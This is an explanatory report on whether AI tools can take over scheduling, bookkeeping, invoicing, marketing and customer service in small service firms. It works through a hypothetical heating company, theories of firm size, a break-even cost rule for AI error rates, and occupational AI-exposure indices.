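# Can AI Replace Office Staff in Small Firms? Automating Routine Functions and the Owner-plus-AI Business

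## Office work in a small firm, and three claims about automating it

Every service business has to handle scheduling, bookkeeping, invoicing, marketing and customer service. These five office functions are much the same in a plumbing company, a dental practice and a small accounting office, and software has done parts of them for decades. Newer tools use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as booking an appointment or posting a payment, as well as writing text. A voice agent is an AI agent that holds spoken telephone conversations. These tools have also brought the idea that an owner with a few software subscriptions can run alone a business that used to need a small team. An owner-plus-AI firm is a business whose owner has no employees and uses AI tools for most office functions.

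A hypothetical heating repair company has five people: an owner who still goes out on jobs, three technicians and a part-time office worker. An outside bookkeeper reviews the accounts and prepares the tax return. Firms of this size are common. *Census breakdown*, in Plumbing & Mechanical, reproduces an older US economic census that counted 84,876 plumbing, heating and cooling establishments, of which 48,446 had one to four employees and 17,814 had five to nine. A single part-time office job is ordinary too. Across contractors of all sizes in this trade, office and administrative jobs made up 12.3% of employment in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or about 0.6 of a person in a firm of five. General office clerks were the largest group, at 3.85% of all jobs, ahead of bookkeeping clerks (2.07%), customer service representatives (1.12%) and dispatchers (0.98%). None of these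 roles would fill a job in a five-person firm, so one person does some of each.

### What the work consists of

| Function | Tasks | Who does them in the heating firm | What software did before language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Take the request; judge its urgency; find a technician with the right skills and a free slot; confirm; rearrange the day when a job overruns | Office worker by day, owner in the evening | Online booking forms, shared calendars, text reminders |
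| Bookkeeping | Capture receipts and bills; assign each to an account; match the records to the bank statement; close the month | Office worker enters, outside bookkeeper checks and closes | Bank downloads, rules for repeat suppliers, totals and reports |
| Invoicing | Collect hours and parts from the technician; price the job; send the bill; record the payment; chase late payers | Owner prices, office worker sends and chases | Templates, tax calculation, payment links, timed reminders |
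| Marketing | Keep the website current; write posts and offers; ask for reviews and answer them; decide what to spend on advertising | Owner, when there is time | Bulk email, timed posts |
| Customer service | Answer calls and messages; explain prices; deal with complaints; pass technical questions to a technician | Office worker, or whoever picks up | Phone menus, voicemail, pages of common questions |

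The tasks within one office function can differ widely. In bookkeeping, for example, arithmetic is the smallest part of the work. Suppose a technician buys a pump and leaves the receipt in the van. Capturing the receipt means getting the date, amount and supplier into the accounting software. Assigning it to an account means deciding whether the pump was a part for a particular job, stock for the shelf or a replacement for the firm's own equipment. The receipt alone may not show this, so the decision may depend on the technician's memory. Matching means comparing each entry with a line on the bank statement and explaining any differences, such as a card deposit that combines three customers' payments, minus a fee. Closing the month means fixing the remaining errors, locking the period and producing the profit figure.

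Bookkeeping clerks also do general office work. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, the US government's task list for the occupation, includes general office duties such as answering the telephone among the core tasks. These duties have an importance score of 81 out of 100, compared with 82 for reconciling records. About 86% of these clerks talk on the phone at work every day.

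Small firms also buy much of their office work from outside. NFIB (2024), the US small-business association, found that 90% of owners had used a professional tax preparer for their latest return. In the UK, HMRC's *Understanding tax administration for businesses* (2025) found that 68% of businesses used an outside agent for at least some tax work, as did 59% of those with no employees. According to Ross Martin's *Taxpayers find agent benefits hard to list*, 60% of UK taxpayers dealing with VAT, the sales tax, said they used their adviser for bookkeeping or daily records. An AI bookkeeping tool in the heating firm would therefore compete partly with an outside bookkeeper, whose monthly bill isn't part of the firm's payroll.

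The owner does the rest of the office work. *SME longitudinal ethnography* (Smith and Hasbrouck, 2025) followed twenty UK owners who filmed their own working lives over 17 months. Most had underestimated the administration when they started. One took client calls from the side of her son's football match. Another hired a virtual assistant, a remote freelance helper, after an employee resigned and blamed the owner's handling of administration. But not every owner wants to hand over all of this work. One spent a great deal of time answering customer feedback himself because he enjoyed it and thought he was good at it.

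Nobody has measured well how many hours this office work takes. The best official data are time diaries, in which people record their activities over one day. *Working for Yourself* (Press, 2025) used US diaries from 2016 to 2019 to compare 2,633 self-employed people with similar wage workers. The self-employed averaged 37.9 hours a week, against 40 for the wage workers, but they were more likely to work on a given Saturday (51.0% against 36.1%) and to be working from about 4:30 in the afternoon onward. This is consistent with owners doing invoices after dinner, though the diaries don't separate invoicing from repairs.

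Figures for administrative hours come from surveys paid for by companies with something to sell. American Express's survey of 1,000 UK owners found an average of 11 hours a week, according to Asian Trader's *Small business owners spend 'twice as much time on admin'*. Censuswide's 2023 poll for the company Time etc found that 251 US entrepreneurs, excluding sole traders, spent 36% of a 45.5-hour week on administration, or about 16 hours, according to Stealth Agents' *Small Business Owner Administrative Time Statistics 2026* (2026). UENI, which sells websites to small firms, surveyed 837 US businesses with five or fewer employees. Their owners spent 22.4% of their time on administration and compliance and reported a median week of 60 hours, which works out to about 13 hours. Sixty hours is hard to reconcile with the diaries, even if owners with staff work longer than the self-employed in general,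 and 22.4% of the diary average would be 8.5 hours. When HMRC asked about tax paperwork alone, many businesses could not say how long it took. These figures support only a rough range of eight to sixteen hours a week.

### What was already automatic

Accounting software had taken over much of the posting and calculating long before language models arrived. In HMRC's 2022 survey, 66% of businesses used software to keep their VAT account, and some could not separate the time they spent on VAT from the time they spent on invoicing, because the program worked out the tax on each invoice. But 61% said software had made no difference to the cost of compliance, and 22% said it had raised it, partly because they were paying their tax agent to explain the software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* also reports that software has automated many of the occupation's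 tasks, yet 35% of the clerks in the O*NET data describe their job as not at all automated.

Very small firms use far less technology than they could buy. NFIB's *Small Business and Technology* (2025) reports that 75% of US firms with one to nine employees have a website, and only 15% of those take payments on it. In UENI's 2024 survey, 31% of owners still used a paper calendar. If the heating firm replaces its paper diary with an AI scheduling tool and saves five hours a week, an ordinary online calendar might have saved three of those hours, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute all five to AI.

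Older software needs input in a fixed form, such as a completed booking page or a bank transaction record. Language models can also handle a rambling voicemail or a photographed receipt, which a person used to have to listen to or read and then type up. A tool that takes the voicemail and books the visit itself is an example of automation, meaning that AI does the task in a person's place. Drafting a reply for the office worker to correct and send is augmentation, where AI helps a person who still does the task. An escalation is the handing of a conversation or task from an AI agent to a person, and it should happen at once if, for example, a caller smells gas. The hours the owner spends reviewing and correcting the tools' output are checking time, which reduces any saving.

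### Three claims

Three different statements tend to travel together under the phrase "AI replaces office staff":

- Software now does a task that a person used to do.
- The firm no longer needs a position it used to pay for.
- The firm has no employees at all.

A trial on a few hundred invoices could establish that software does the task, but not how it would affect payroll. Suppose the heating firm's office worker is paid for 24 hours a week and spends four of them on invoices. If software does all the invoicing, the owner can cut her hours, have her chase late payers, or have her answer calls that now go to voicemail. Which option pays best depends on costs and demand, which an invoicing trial doesn't measure.

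Removing the position is much harder, since everything done in those 24 hours has to be covered, including the jobs that come up twice a year. Whatever the tools can't do falls to someone else, and in a firm this small that is usually the owner, who may be out repairing a boiler during office hours. NFIB found in 2025 that 98% of small employers using AI had seen no change in their number of employees. This is consistent with tasks being easier to automate than positions, but it is weak evidence that the difference will last, because only 24% of the owners used AI at all and the tools have improved a great deal since.

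Even if software handled all five office functions perfectly, the heating firm would still employ its three technicians, since an owner working alone can repair only one boiler at a time. The claim that a business can run with no employees fits one where the owner does the work being sold and the only other job is in the office, such as a solo accountancy or design business. A dental practice is more like the heating firm, since the dentist still needs someone at the chair.

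One-person firms were already common in the building trades. The National Association of Home Builders' *Most Home Builders are Small Businesses* (2025) estimates from 2022 data that nearly 80% of US home building and specialty trade firms were self-employed contractors. US statistics class such a business as a nonemployer firm, meaning that it has receipts but no paid employees. The Census Bureau (2025) sets the minimum at $1,000 of receipts a year, or $1 in construction. Gig Economy Data Hub's *Nonemployer Statistics (NES)* counts about 30 million nonemployer firms in 2023, but the category is a poor stand-in for owner-plus-AI firms. It includes many sideline businesses, and it can include a company staffed entirely by contractors because its payroll is zero. It usually excludes a one-person company whose owner incorporates and draws a salary, because the company then becomes an employer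 firm, as the Census Bureau's *Guide to the 1997 Economic Census* explains.

### Shrinking and never hiring

A firm can end up with no employees in two ways. The heating company could let its office worker go, which would count as a lost job. Or a technician could leave to start a rival business and never hire an office worker, because a voice agent answers the phone. No one is dismissed in that case, so layoff data would miss it. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Palagashvili calls growth in solo businesses a separate and less visible margin of adjustment. In the Hoover Institution interview *AI-Powered Business Formation*, she suggests that AI could make self-employment cheaper as well as removing jobs.

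Never hiring office staff is easier to imagine than replacing them. A new owner has no colleague to dismiss and no habits to change, and can choose work that suits a firm of one. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maor Shlomo, who had built a data business of more than 100 people and then set out to build his next company without any of them. His product was software, which requires no on-site work. Cheaper office work could also lower a trade's minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce at a competitive cost. Some owners who start alone may still hire later. Nearly a third of nonemployer firms in a 2025 survey planned to add employees within a year, according to Fed Small Business' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026).

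A new firm first appears in US data when it applies for a business tax number. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that solo (nonemployer-type) applications, which show no sign of near-term hiring, have grown by more than 20% since early 2025, partly because of tax changes. The Census Bureau partly guesses which applicants will hire. It treats an application as likely to lead to hiring if it comes from a corporation, mentions employees or planned wages, or falls in certain industries, including parts of construction such as specialty trades. A technician who starts a one-person heating firm could therefore count as a probable employer even without plans to hire.

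### Kinds of evidence

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Theory can show whether cheaper office work makes firms larger or smaller, and under what conditions, but not by how much. Exposure is a score for how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up; it helps to rank occupations but does not predict job loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score AI systems, often by completion rate, the share of test tasks or calls in which the system did every required step correctly. Benchmarks help show whether software can do a task, but under tidier conditions than a heating firm's phone line. In a field experiment, researchers give a tool to some workers or firms at random and compare them with the rest. This is the best way to learn what the tool caused, although the setting is often a large company and a single function. Case reports can prove that something is possible,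 but successful owners are more likely to attract a reporter. Even Smith and Hasbrouck, who chose their twenty owners for variety, describe the findings as "illustrative, rather than representative". Surveys record what owners believe and remember, while business records show what firms did, usually without the reason. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a firm as a user when its bank account pays for an AI service. This method avoids wishful answers but misses owners who write every quote with a free chatbot.

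## Why cheaper office work could shrink a firm, or enlarge it

The standard economic account of why firms are the size they are comes from Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why firms exist when an owner could in principle buy every piece of work on the market. The heating firm, for example, could pay a freelance dispatcher per call and a freelance clerk per invoice. Coase's answer was that using the market has costs, because the owner has to find out the going price and negotiate a separate contract for each piece of work. Hiring replaces those contracts with a single one, under which the employee follows the owner's directions, within limits, for a wage.

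An employment contract is useful because it leaves the exact tasks open. An owner who hires an office worker in January can't list everything the job will require in March. Coase expected firms to appear where buyers can't specify the work in advance, which happens more often with labour than with goods. Older office software resembles a detailed contract because its forms and rules are set in advance. An owner can instruct a language model in ordinary words on the day, much as they would an employee, which weakens one of the reasons for hiring.

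Coase argued that a firm takes on more work until handling one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying it outside. The inside cost rises because the owner has to divide their attention further, and it rises faster when the transactions are of different kinds or in different places. Coase listed the telephone among the inventions that enlarge firms, since it lets an owner direct people at a distance. But he added in a footnote that the telephone also makes it easier to buy from others, and that firms would shrink if it cut the cost of using the market by more than it cut the cost of organising work inside the firm. AI tools can also lower either cost, since they can write a brief for a freelancer or help the owner manage a fourth technician, and Coase's theory doesn't predict which cost will fall further.

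### The argument for smaller firms

In the Hoover Institution interview, Palagashvili applies Coase first to ride-hailing apps, where two-way ratings and built-in payments made it acceptable to get into a stranger's car, and then to AI. Her argument for more one-person businesses has four steps:

1. Some support work doesn't shrink in proportion to a firm's sales.
2. Until recently, getting that work done meant paying a team.
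3. Larger firms had an advantage, because they spread the team's wages over more sales.
4. AI tools now do much of the work at a price one person can afford, so the minimum efficient scale falls.

Invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose someone has to be near the phone 24 hours a week, however many jobs come in, at $25 an hour, or $2,600 a month. The heating firm's owner and three technicians do a total of 160 jobs a month, so the office costs about $16 a job. A heating engineer working alone does 40 jobs and would pay $65 a job for the same cover, about $49 more. If tools did all the office work for $500 a month, the firm would pay about $3 a job and the lone engineer $12.50, and the gap would shrink to a little over $9.

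The claim that support work used to require a team is the weakest step in the argument when applied to a heating firm. Many one-person trade businesses have managed for years with voicemail, evening paperwork and an outside bookkeeper. Palagashvili's example is a consultant who once relied on colleagues for slides, copy-editing and research, and who can now leave the firm and use AI tools instead. An accountant setting up alone is in a similar position. A heating engineer who works alone also loses holiday cover and help with lifting heavy boilers, which cheaper office work doesn't replace.

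The economics blogger Noah Smith makes the same prediction more broadly in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. He expects the best team size for many businesses to fall to one person or a few. He also expects larger companies to want generalists who learn where the tools fail and fill the gaps, a job much like the one the heating firm's office worker already has.

Paperwork gives new owners another reason to work alone. Steven Davis, the economist who hosts the Hoover interview, points out that hiring even one employee brings a lot of paperwork and overhead, and that a payroll service removes only part of it, for a fee. The cost is largely fixed, so it matters most when the first employee works few hours. If the paperwork takes three hours of the owner's time a month, valued at $60 an hour, it adds 72% to the cost of an employee who works ten hours a month at $25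 an hour, but only 7% for one who works a hundred. Coase noted that sales taxes, which fall on market transactions, encourage firms to do more work inside. Employer paperwork has the opposite effect, but mainly on owners who have never hired. The heating firm already runs a payroll for its technicians, so letting the office worker go would save it very little paperwork.

### Reasons the same tools could add staff

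Davis objects that if AI makes it easier to work without employees, it should also make it easier to work with freelancers, and that remote work had made freelancing more common before ChatGPT appeared. This is one reason growth in solo business applications can't be credited to AI on timing alone. He also asks why Palagashvili's argument doesn't predict more firms with a few employees. She agrees that it could, and says she didn't test for it.

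The invented figures support Davis here. A two-person heating firm doing 80 jobs a month would see its office cost fall from about $33 a job to about $6, so its cost disadvantage against the larger firm would almost disappear too. Once office costs no longer favour any particular size, the best size depends on the other advantages of having a colleague. An engineer who stayed alone because he dreaded the scheduling and invoicing for two might now take on a technician.

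A different objection concerns the office job itself. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from an idea that the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the tasks in a job multiply, so one botched task spoils the rest. A correctly priced invoice is worth little if the technician went to the wrong house. The worker's hours are fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others.

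Imas works through the algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A worker with *t* hours and *n* equally important tasks spends *t/n* hours on each. If software takes over *k* of them, each remaining task gets *t/(n − k)*. Say the office worker has five tasks, the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets, and software takes over invoicing. Each of the other four then gets 25% more time and becomes 25% better. Since qualities multiply, together the four contribute 1.25⁴, or 2.44, times as much as before. The office's output rises as long as the software does the invoicing at least 41% as well as she did.

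That threshold surely favors the software too much, because a booking doesn't get 25% better when the call lasts 25% longer. The direction is still plausible. An office worker with fewer invoices to process can call back the customer who left a confused message, and her hours may become worth more to the firm. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores that add up a job's exposed tasks will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other.

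Their model also implies that firms may adopt tools in bundles, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. Similarly, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that when production runs through a sequence of steps, a firm can do best by giving AI a step that a person does better, if AI already handles the steps on either side. For the heating firm, the steps might be taking a call, choosing a technician and texting a confirmation. The office worker may choose technicians better than the software does, but she has to read what came before and pass on the result. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. On this reasoning, booking by phone is a better candidate for full automation than bookkeeping, which stops whenever somebody has to ask a technician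 what the pump was for.

Demand may grow as well. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. The firm hires if the elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by more than 1%. The usual historical example is the bank teller. According to the economist James Bessen, cited by Gans in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, each branch needed fewer tellers after cash machines spread, which made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them.

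The size of this effect depends on how much of the price is office work. Office work accounts for $16 of the heating firm's $300 repair, so halving that cost would let the firm cut its price by less than 3%, which would persuade few people to repair a boiler. The firm is more likely to gain work by answering more calls, since a customer who reaches voicemail may ring another firm. In a small accounting office, routine record work makes up much more of the bill, so cheaper processing could lower prices enough to attract businesses that now do their own books.

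### AI as a worker or as a problem solver

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) gives AI a place in the hierarchy, rather than treating it only as something that takes over tasks. In the model, everyone has a level of knowledge, *z*, the share of problems that person can solve alone. Workers who get stuck on a problem ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, and each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support *n* = 1/[*h*(1 − *z*)] workers. If *h* is one half, a solver can support about 3.5 workers who solve 42.5% of problems alone, or about 13 who solve 85%.

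AI can be the worker, attempting routine problems and passing the rest to a person. A firm with one human solver and several AI workers is very close to an owner-plus-AI firm. AI can also be the solver, advising people who do the routine work, as when a technician asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar boiler.

The effect on firm size depends on how good the AI is. If it is about as capable as the people who did routine work before, some of those people become solvers, who handle exceptions, and both the smallest and the largest firms shrink. If it is as capable as the former solvers, some of those solvers move down to routine work, and the smallest and largest firms both grow. But Ide and Talamàs measure size by output. When the AI is good enough, the largest firms are ones in which a single person supervises AI workers, so a firm with a headcount of one can be very large by their measure. The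 number of firms with a solver rises in both cases. In a simulated population of 100 million people, it goes from 23.6 million to 46.7 million with the weaker AI and to 29.3 million with the stronger one.

These results fit an accounting office better than a plumbing firm, because firms in the model need only knowledge and time, not vans or boilers. They also have no fixed costs, and all have the same AI. In the 2025 revision, Ide and Talamàs put more weight on who gains. AI that works on its own mostly helps the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most but leads to lower total output. An owner who uses the tools only for advice would keep the office worker and make her better at her job, while one who lets them act alone would be paying for AI that competes with her.

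### When replacing paid hours pays

The theories leave the direction open, but an owner deciding about a particular function can work it out from a few numbers. Replacing paid hours with an AI tool pays if

*wH* > *s* + *vc* + *NpL*

On the left, *w* is the full hourly cost of the employee and *H* is the number of hours the firm stops paying for. On the right, *s* is the subscription, *v* the value of an hour of the owner's time, *c* the hours spent checking, *N* the number of transactions, *p* the share that go wrong and *L* the average cost of an error. Both sides are monthly totals.

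The numbers in the next table are illustrative. Suppose that each month the heating firm's office worker spends 40 hours on the phones at $25 an hour and handles 200 calls. A voice agent costs $250, the owner spends six hours at $60 an hour checking its bookings, and each error costs $40 for a wasted trip or a lost customer.

| Monthly cost of the phones | Office worker | AI, 4% errors | AI, 8% errors | AI, 8% errors, two checking hours |
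|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $1,000 | – | – | – |
| Subscription | – | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Owner's checking time | – | $360 | $360 | $120 |
| Errors | – | $320 | $640 | $640 |
| Total | $1,000 | $930 | $1,250 | $1,010 |

At 4% errors the firm saves $70 a month, and at 8% it loses $250. The break-even error rate is just under 4.9%, so about two more calls with errors each month would erase the saving, and an owner could easily miss them. Measured error rates for real tools therefore matter much more than subscription prices. At 8% errors with six hours of checking, even a free voice agent would only break even, because checking and errors alone would cost $1,000.

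Checking less also lets more errors through. In the last column, the owner cuts checking from six hours to two, which saves $240, but errors double from 4% to 8% and cost $320 more. An owner who stops checking because the tool seems reliable may not find out about the errors until customers complain.

Four details change the result:

- People make mistakes too. If the office worker misbooks 2% of calls, only the errors beyond those count against the AI, and its cost at 4% falls from $930 to $770.
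- An average error cost can hide a rare disaster. If one call in 10,000 is a gas leak that the agent treats as routine, at a cost of $20,000, that adds $400 a month and wipes out the saving.
- The left side counts only hours the firm stops paying for. If the office worker stays on the same hours, *H* is zero, and the tool has to pay for itself through whatever she does instead.
- Extra sales aren't in the rule. If the agent picks up evening calls that bring in three more repairs a month, each worth $150 after costs, the loss at 8% errors becomes a $200 gain. But the technicians need time for those repairs, and if there are enough of them the firm hires.

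The value of the owner's time is the hardest figure to estimate. Coase mentions small shopkeepers who were said to earn less than their assistants, apparently because they liked being their own boss. An owner like that may count an evening spent checking the AI's work as free, which would make the AI look cheaper than it is.

### From paid hours to a whole position

The office worker costs $2,600 a month for 104 hours, or 24 hours a week. Phones take 40 of the monthly hours and invoices about 17. If tools took over both, about 47 hours of other work would remain. If the owner did that work, the time would be worth $2,820 at $60 an hour, more than the worker's full monthly cost. The firm would do better to keep her for those 47 hours at $1,175, if she would accept 11 hours a week, or to give the work to a freelancer, as Davis's objection suggests.

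A position disappears only if every function it bundles can go somewhere else. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, argues that AI's effect on a job depends on how hard it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. According to notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks stay bundled when they need to be coordinated, when knowledge gained in one helps with another, or when their results can only be measured together. The second reason applies to the heating firm, where the office worker who chases late payers recognises one who calls for an urgent repair. Separate tools for calls and invoices would need to share payment records to do the same.

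Imas adds that a firm has more reason to automate a task when it is the last one left in a job, because the firm saves the whole wage only then. A call-centre agent who only takes bookings is therefore more at risk than a small firm's office worker who does a little of everything, even if their exposure scores are identical. The office worker's varied tasks give her some protection, but this can end abruptly, because each tool may save little until the last one eliminates her position.

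Gans thinks displacement may be more direct in clerical work. For example, software might take over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, leaving the clerk to handle exceptions and talk to clients. That work is harder, so wages can rise while fewer people qualify for the job. In the heating firm, it might go to the outside bookkeeper or to the owner. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling can protect the top job, which in a firm of five is the owner's, while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

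If tools could cover all 104 hours on the same terms as the phones at 4% errors, subscriptions would cost $650 a month, errors $832, and 15.6 hours of checking $936 at $60 an hour. The total is $2,418, a saving of $182. But the owner's time isn't always worth $60 an hour. The first few hours of checking may come out of a quiet evening, and later ones out of repairs the firm could have billed. If the 15.6 hours are worth more than about $72 each on average, the tools cost more than the employee did.

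The Ide and Talamàs formula expresses the same limit in general terms. Checking takes six hours for every 40 hours of work replaced, or 0.15 hours per hour of work, so an owner who did nothing else could supervise AI doing the work of six or seven full-time workers. The heating firm's office work would occupy only 0.6 of a full-time worker, so an owner at a desk all day would have attention to spare.

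The formula also assumes that the solver can deal with problems one after another without any becoming urgent. In practice, escalations arrive whenever callers ring. An accountant can take one between two tax returns, but a dentist treating a patient or a heating engineer replacing a gas valve can't stop to take one, even with ten free hours later in the week.

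## Which office jobs are rated most exposed, and whether their employment has fallen

Most economists who score occupations for their exposure to AI start from the O*NET task lists, which now cover 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. They rate each task, weight the ratings by how much of the working week each task takes, and add them up to get a score, usually between 0 and 1.

### From a list of tasks to a score

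The best-known rating rule comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate every O*NET task in 2023. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the same saving would need extra software built around the chatbot or the ability to read images, and 0 if neither would be enough.

The next table applies the rule to a bookkeeping clerk in a small firm. The tasks, hours and ratings are invented.

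| Task | Share of working time | Rating | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter receipts and bills in the accounting software | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Match the entries to the bank statement | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Answer the telephone | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Write to customers who owe money | 15% | 1 | 0.150 |
| Collect paper receipts from the vans | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.525 |

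A job's score is the average of its tasks' ratings, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. A score of 0.525 doesn't mean software will take over 52.5% of the job.

The clerk's score depends heavily on the 0.5 rating, which three of the five tasks have. Counting those tasks in full would raise the score to 0.90, and leaving them out would cut it to 0.15. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models rate all the O*NET tasks again, then varied the credit given to tasks rated 0.5. With a weight of 0.5, their main index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings did, but it counted more when they gave credit only for what a chatbot can do alone. They conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. The owner of a single firm has an easier decision than an economist measuring the whole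 country, because the owner can find out whether anyone sells a link between an AI tool and the firm's accounting program.

An older index, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, rates human abilities instead of tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Experts first assessed progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers then judged how closely each area relates to abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension or arm-hand steadiness. Each occupation's score depends on which abilities matter in it and is relative to the average occupation. A high score can therefore mean either that AI could replace people in a job or that it could help them.

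The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, published a new index in 2025 that doesn't depend on American job descriptions. Gmyrek and colleagues built it from Polish task data, worker surveys and expert assessments. It covers 3,265 tasks in 427 occupations, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), and an occupation's score is the plain average of its task scores. Weighting tasks equally would lower the invented clerk's score only slightly, from 0.525 to 0.50, but it can distort the score of a job in which one task takes up most of the day.

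Clerical jobs are rated the most exposed in the ILO index. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. The ILO ranking agrees reasonably well with American indices. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) compared it with two of them across 130 occupation groups in India and found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

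### A score based on what people use AI for

All of these indices estimate what AI could do. Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, adds what people were actually using it for. A task contributes to their score, which they call observed exposure, only under two conditions:

- Claude's work-related traffic contains at least 100 uses of it.
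- GPT-4 rated it 0.5 or higher in 2023.

Each qualifying task then gets a weight between 0.5 and 1, with fully automated use counted in full and use in which AI only assists a person counted as half. Finally, they multiply this weight by the share of working time the task takes, which they had Claude estimate.

Suppose the traffic contains many examples of automated receipt entry and of letters to late payers that people edit before sending, but too few of the clerk's other tasks. The clerk's observed exposure would be 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.375. Telephone work would add nothing, even if thousands of firms had given it to a voice agent that runs on another company's model. A task that GPT-4 rated 0 in 2023 can't count, however often people now use Claude for it.

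Most tasks don't meet these conditions. Mouchel and colleagues matched the Anthropic data to the O*NET tasks and found that only 7.6% of the matched tasks had a score above zero. They treat a positive score as good evidence that people use AI for a task, but a zero as ambiguous, since people may be using AI for it through a specialised product that Anthropic can't see.

### Scores for the five office functions

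*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, lists Anthropic's exposure scores next to Bureau of Labor Statistics data on employment and pay. The table gives the occupations closest to the five office functions, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| Function | Nearest occupation | Observed exposure | Employment, 2022–24 | Real pay, 2022–24 |
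|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Receptionists and information clerks | 0.43 | −4.6% | +3.6% |
| Scheduling | Dispatchers (not emergency services) | 0.23 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Bookkeeping | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 0.31 | −6.1% | +2.2% |
| Invoicing | Billing and posting clerks | 0.19 | −5.5% | +2.9% |
| Invoicing | Bill and account collectors | 0.30 | −18.6% | +5.2% |
| Marketing | Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
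| Customer service | Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| A mixture | General office clerks | 0.45 | −0.3% | +3.0% |

Customer service representatives have the second-highest score of any occupation, 0.70, after computer programmers at 0.75. Their score means that tasks filling at least 70% of their working time appear in Claude's traffic often enough to count, not that AI handles 70% of customer calls. CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* explained such percentages as the share of tasks that AI could potentially speed up, which is closer to what Eloundou and colleagues measured.

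The indices disagree most about scheduling and invoicing. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, billing clerks scored 0.64 in the ILO's 2023 index, the third-highest score of all occupations, but Anthropic's score for them is 0.19. Dispatchers came fifth, at 0.73, when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged several older indices, but Anthropic gives them 0.23. The gap may exist mainly because dispatching and billing usually happen inside specialised programs, where a worker has no reason to paste the job into a chatbot, rather than because of what AI can do. By contrast, Massenkoff and McCrory say that the main customer service tasks increasingly appear in traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own systems. A plumbing company is unlikely to do that itself, though its software supplier may.

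British ratings differ on customer service. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks occupations from least to most exposed. The group containing clerical workers, lower managers and associate professionals averages the 65th percentile, while the group containing customer service workers, machine operatives and elementary occupations averages the 14th. The ratings are higher for jobs built around reading and writing long texts, which helps to explain the difference. The group average also doesn't show where customer service staff would rank by themselves.

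Two indices based on real use agree less closely than two that estimate what AI could do. Edlich and Slok report a correlation of 0.55 between Anthropic's scores and a similar index built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, compared with 0.85 between the Felten and Eloundou indices. Each company has data only on its own customers, so an occupation can score low because its workers use another company's AI.

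In a small firm, the choice of job title also changes the score. The heating company's office worker spends 40 of her 104 monthly hours on the phones, 17 on invoices and 47 on general office work. The time-weighted average of Anthropic's scores is 0.50 if her phone hours count as customer service and 0.40 if they count as reception work. Edlich and Slok class an occupation as highly exposed from 0.5 upwards, so her job could fall on either side of their threshold depending on how her phone hours are classified.

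Exposure differs more clearly between types of firm. Dentists score 0.03 and heating and air conditioning mechanics 0.02, so the work these businesses sell has little exposure to AI. Accountants and auditors score 0.35, slightly above bookkeeping clerks. In a small accounting office, the owner's work is therefore about as exposed as the clerk's, and software that does the clerk's work may also help clients do without the firm.

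### What the scores leave out

None of the scores measure reliability. The 2023 rule rates a task by whether AI can halve the time it takes at equal quality, which is a judgement about a typical case. A voice agent for the heating firm's phones saved money if 4% of calls went wrong, but not if 8% did. Two tasks could both be rated 1 even if mistakes are harmless in one and lose a customer in the other.

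Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the exposure scores also aren't linked to wages, investment costs or the cost of adjusting to a new system. A call-handling system that takes 50 hours to set up affects the exposure score equally for a company with 200 calls a month and one with 200,000, though the larger company spends far less setup time per call.

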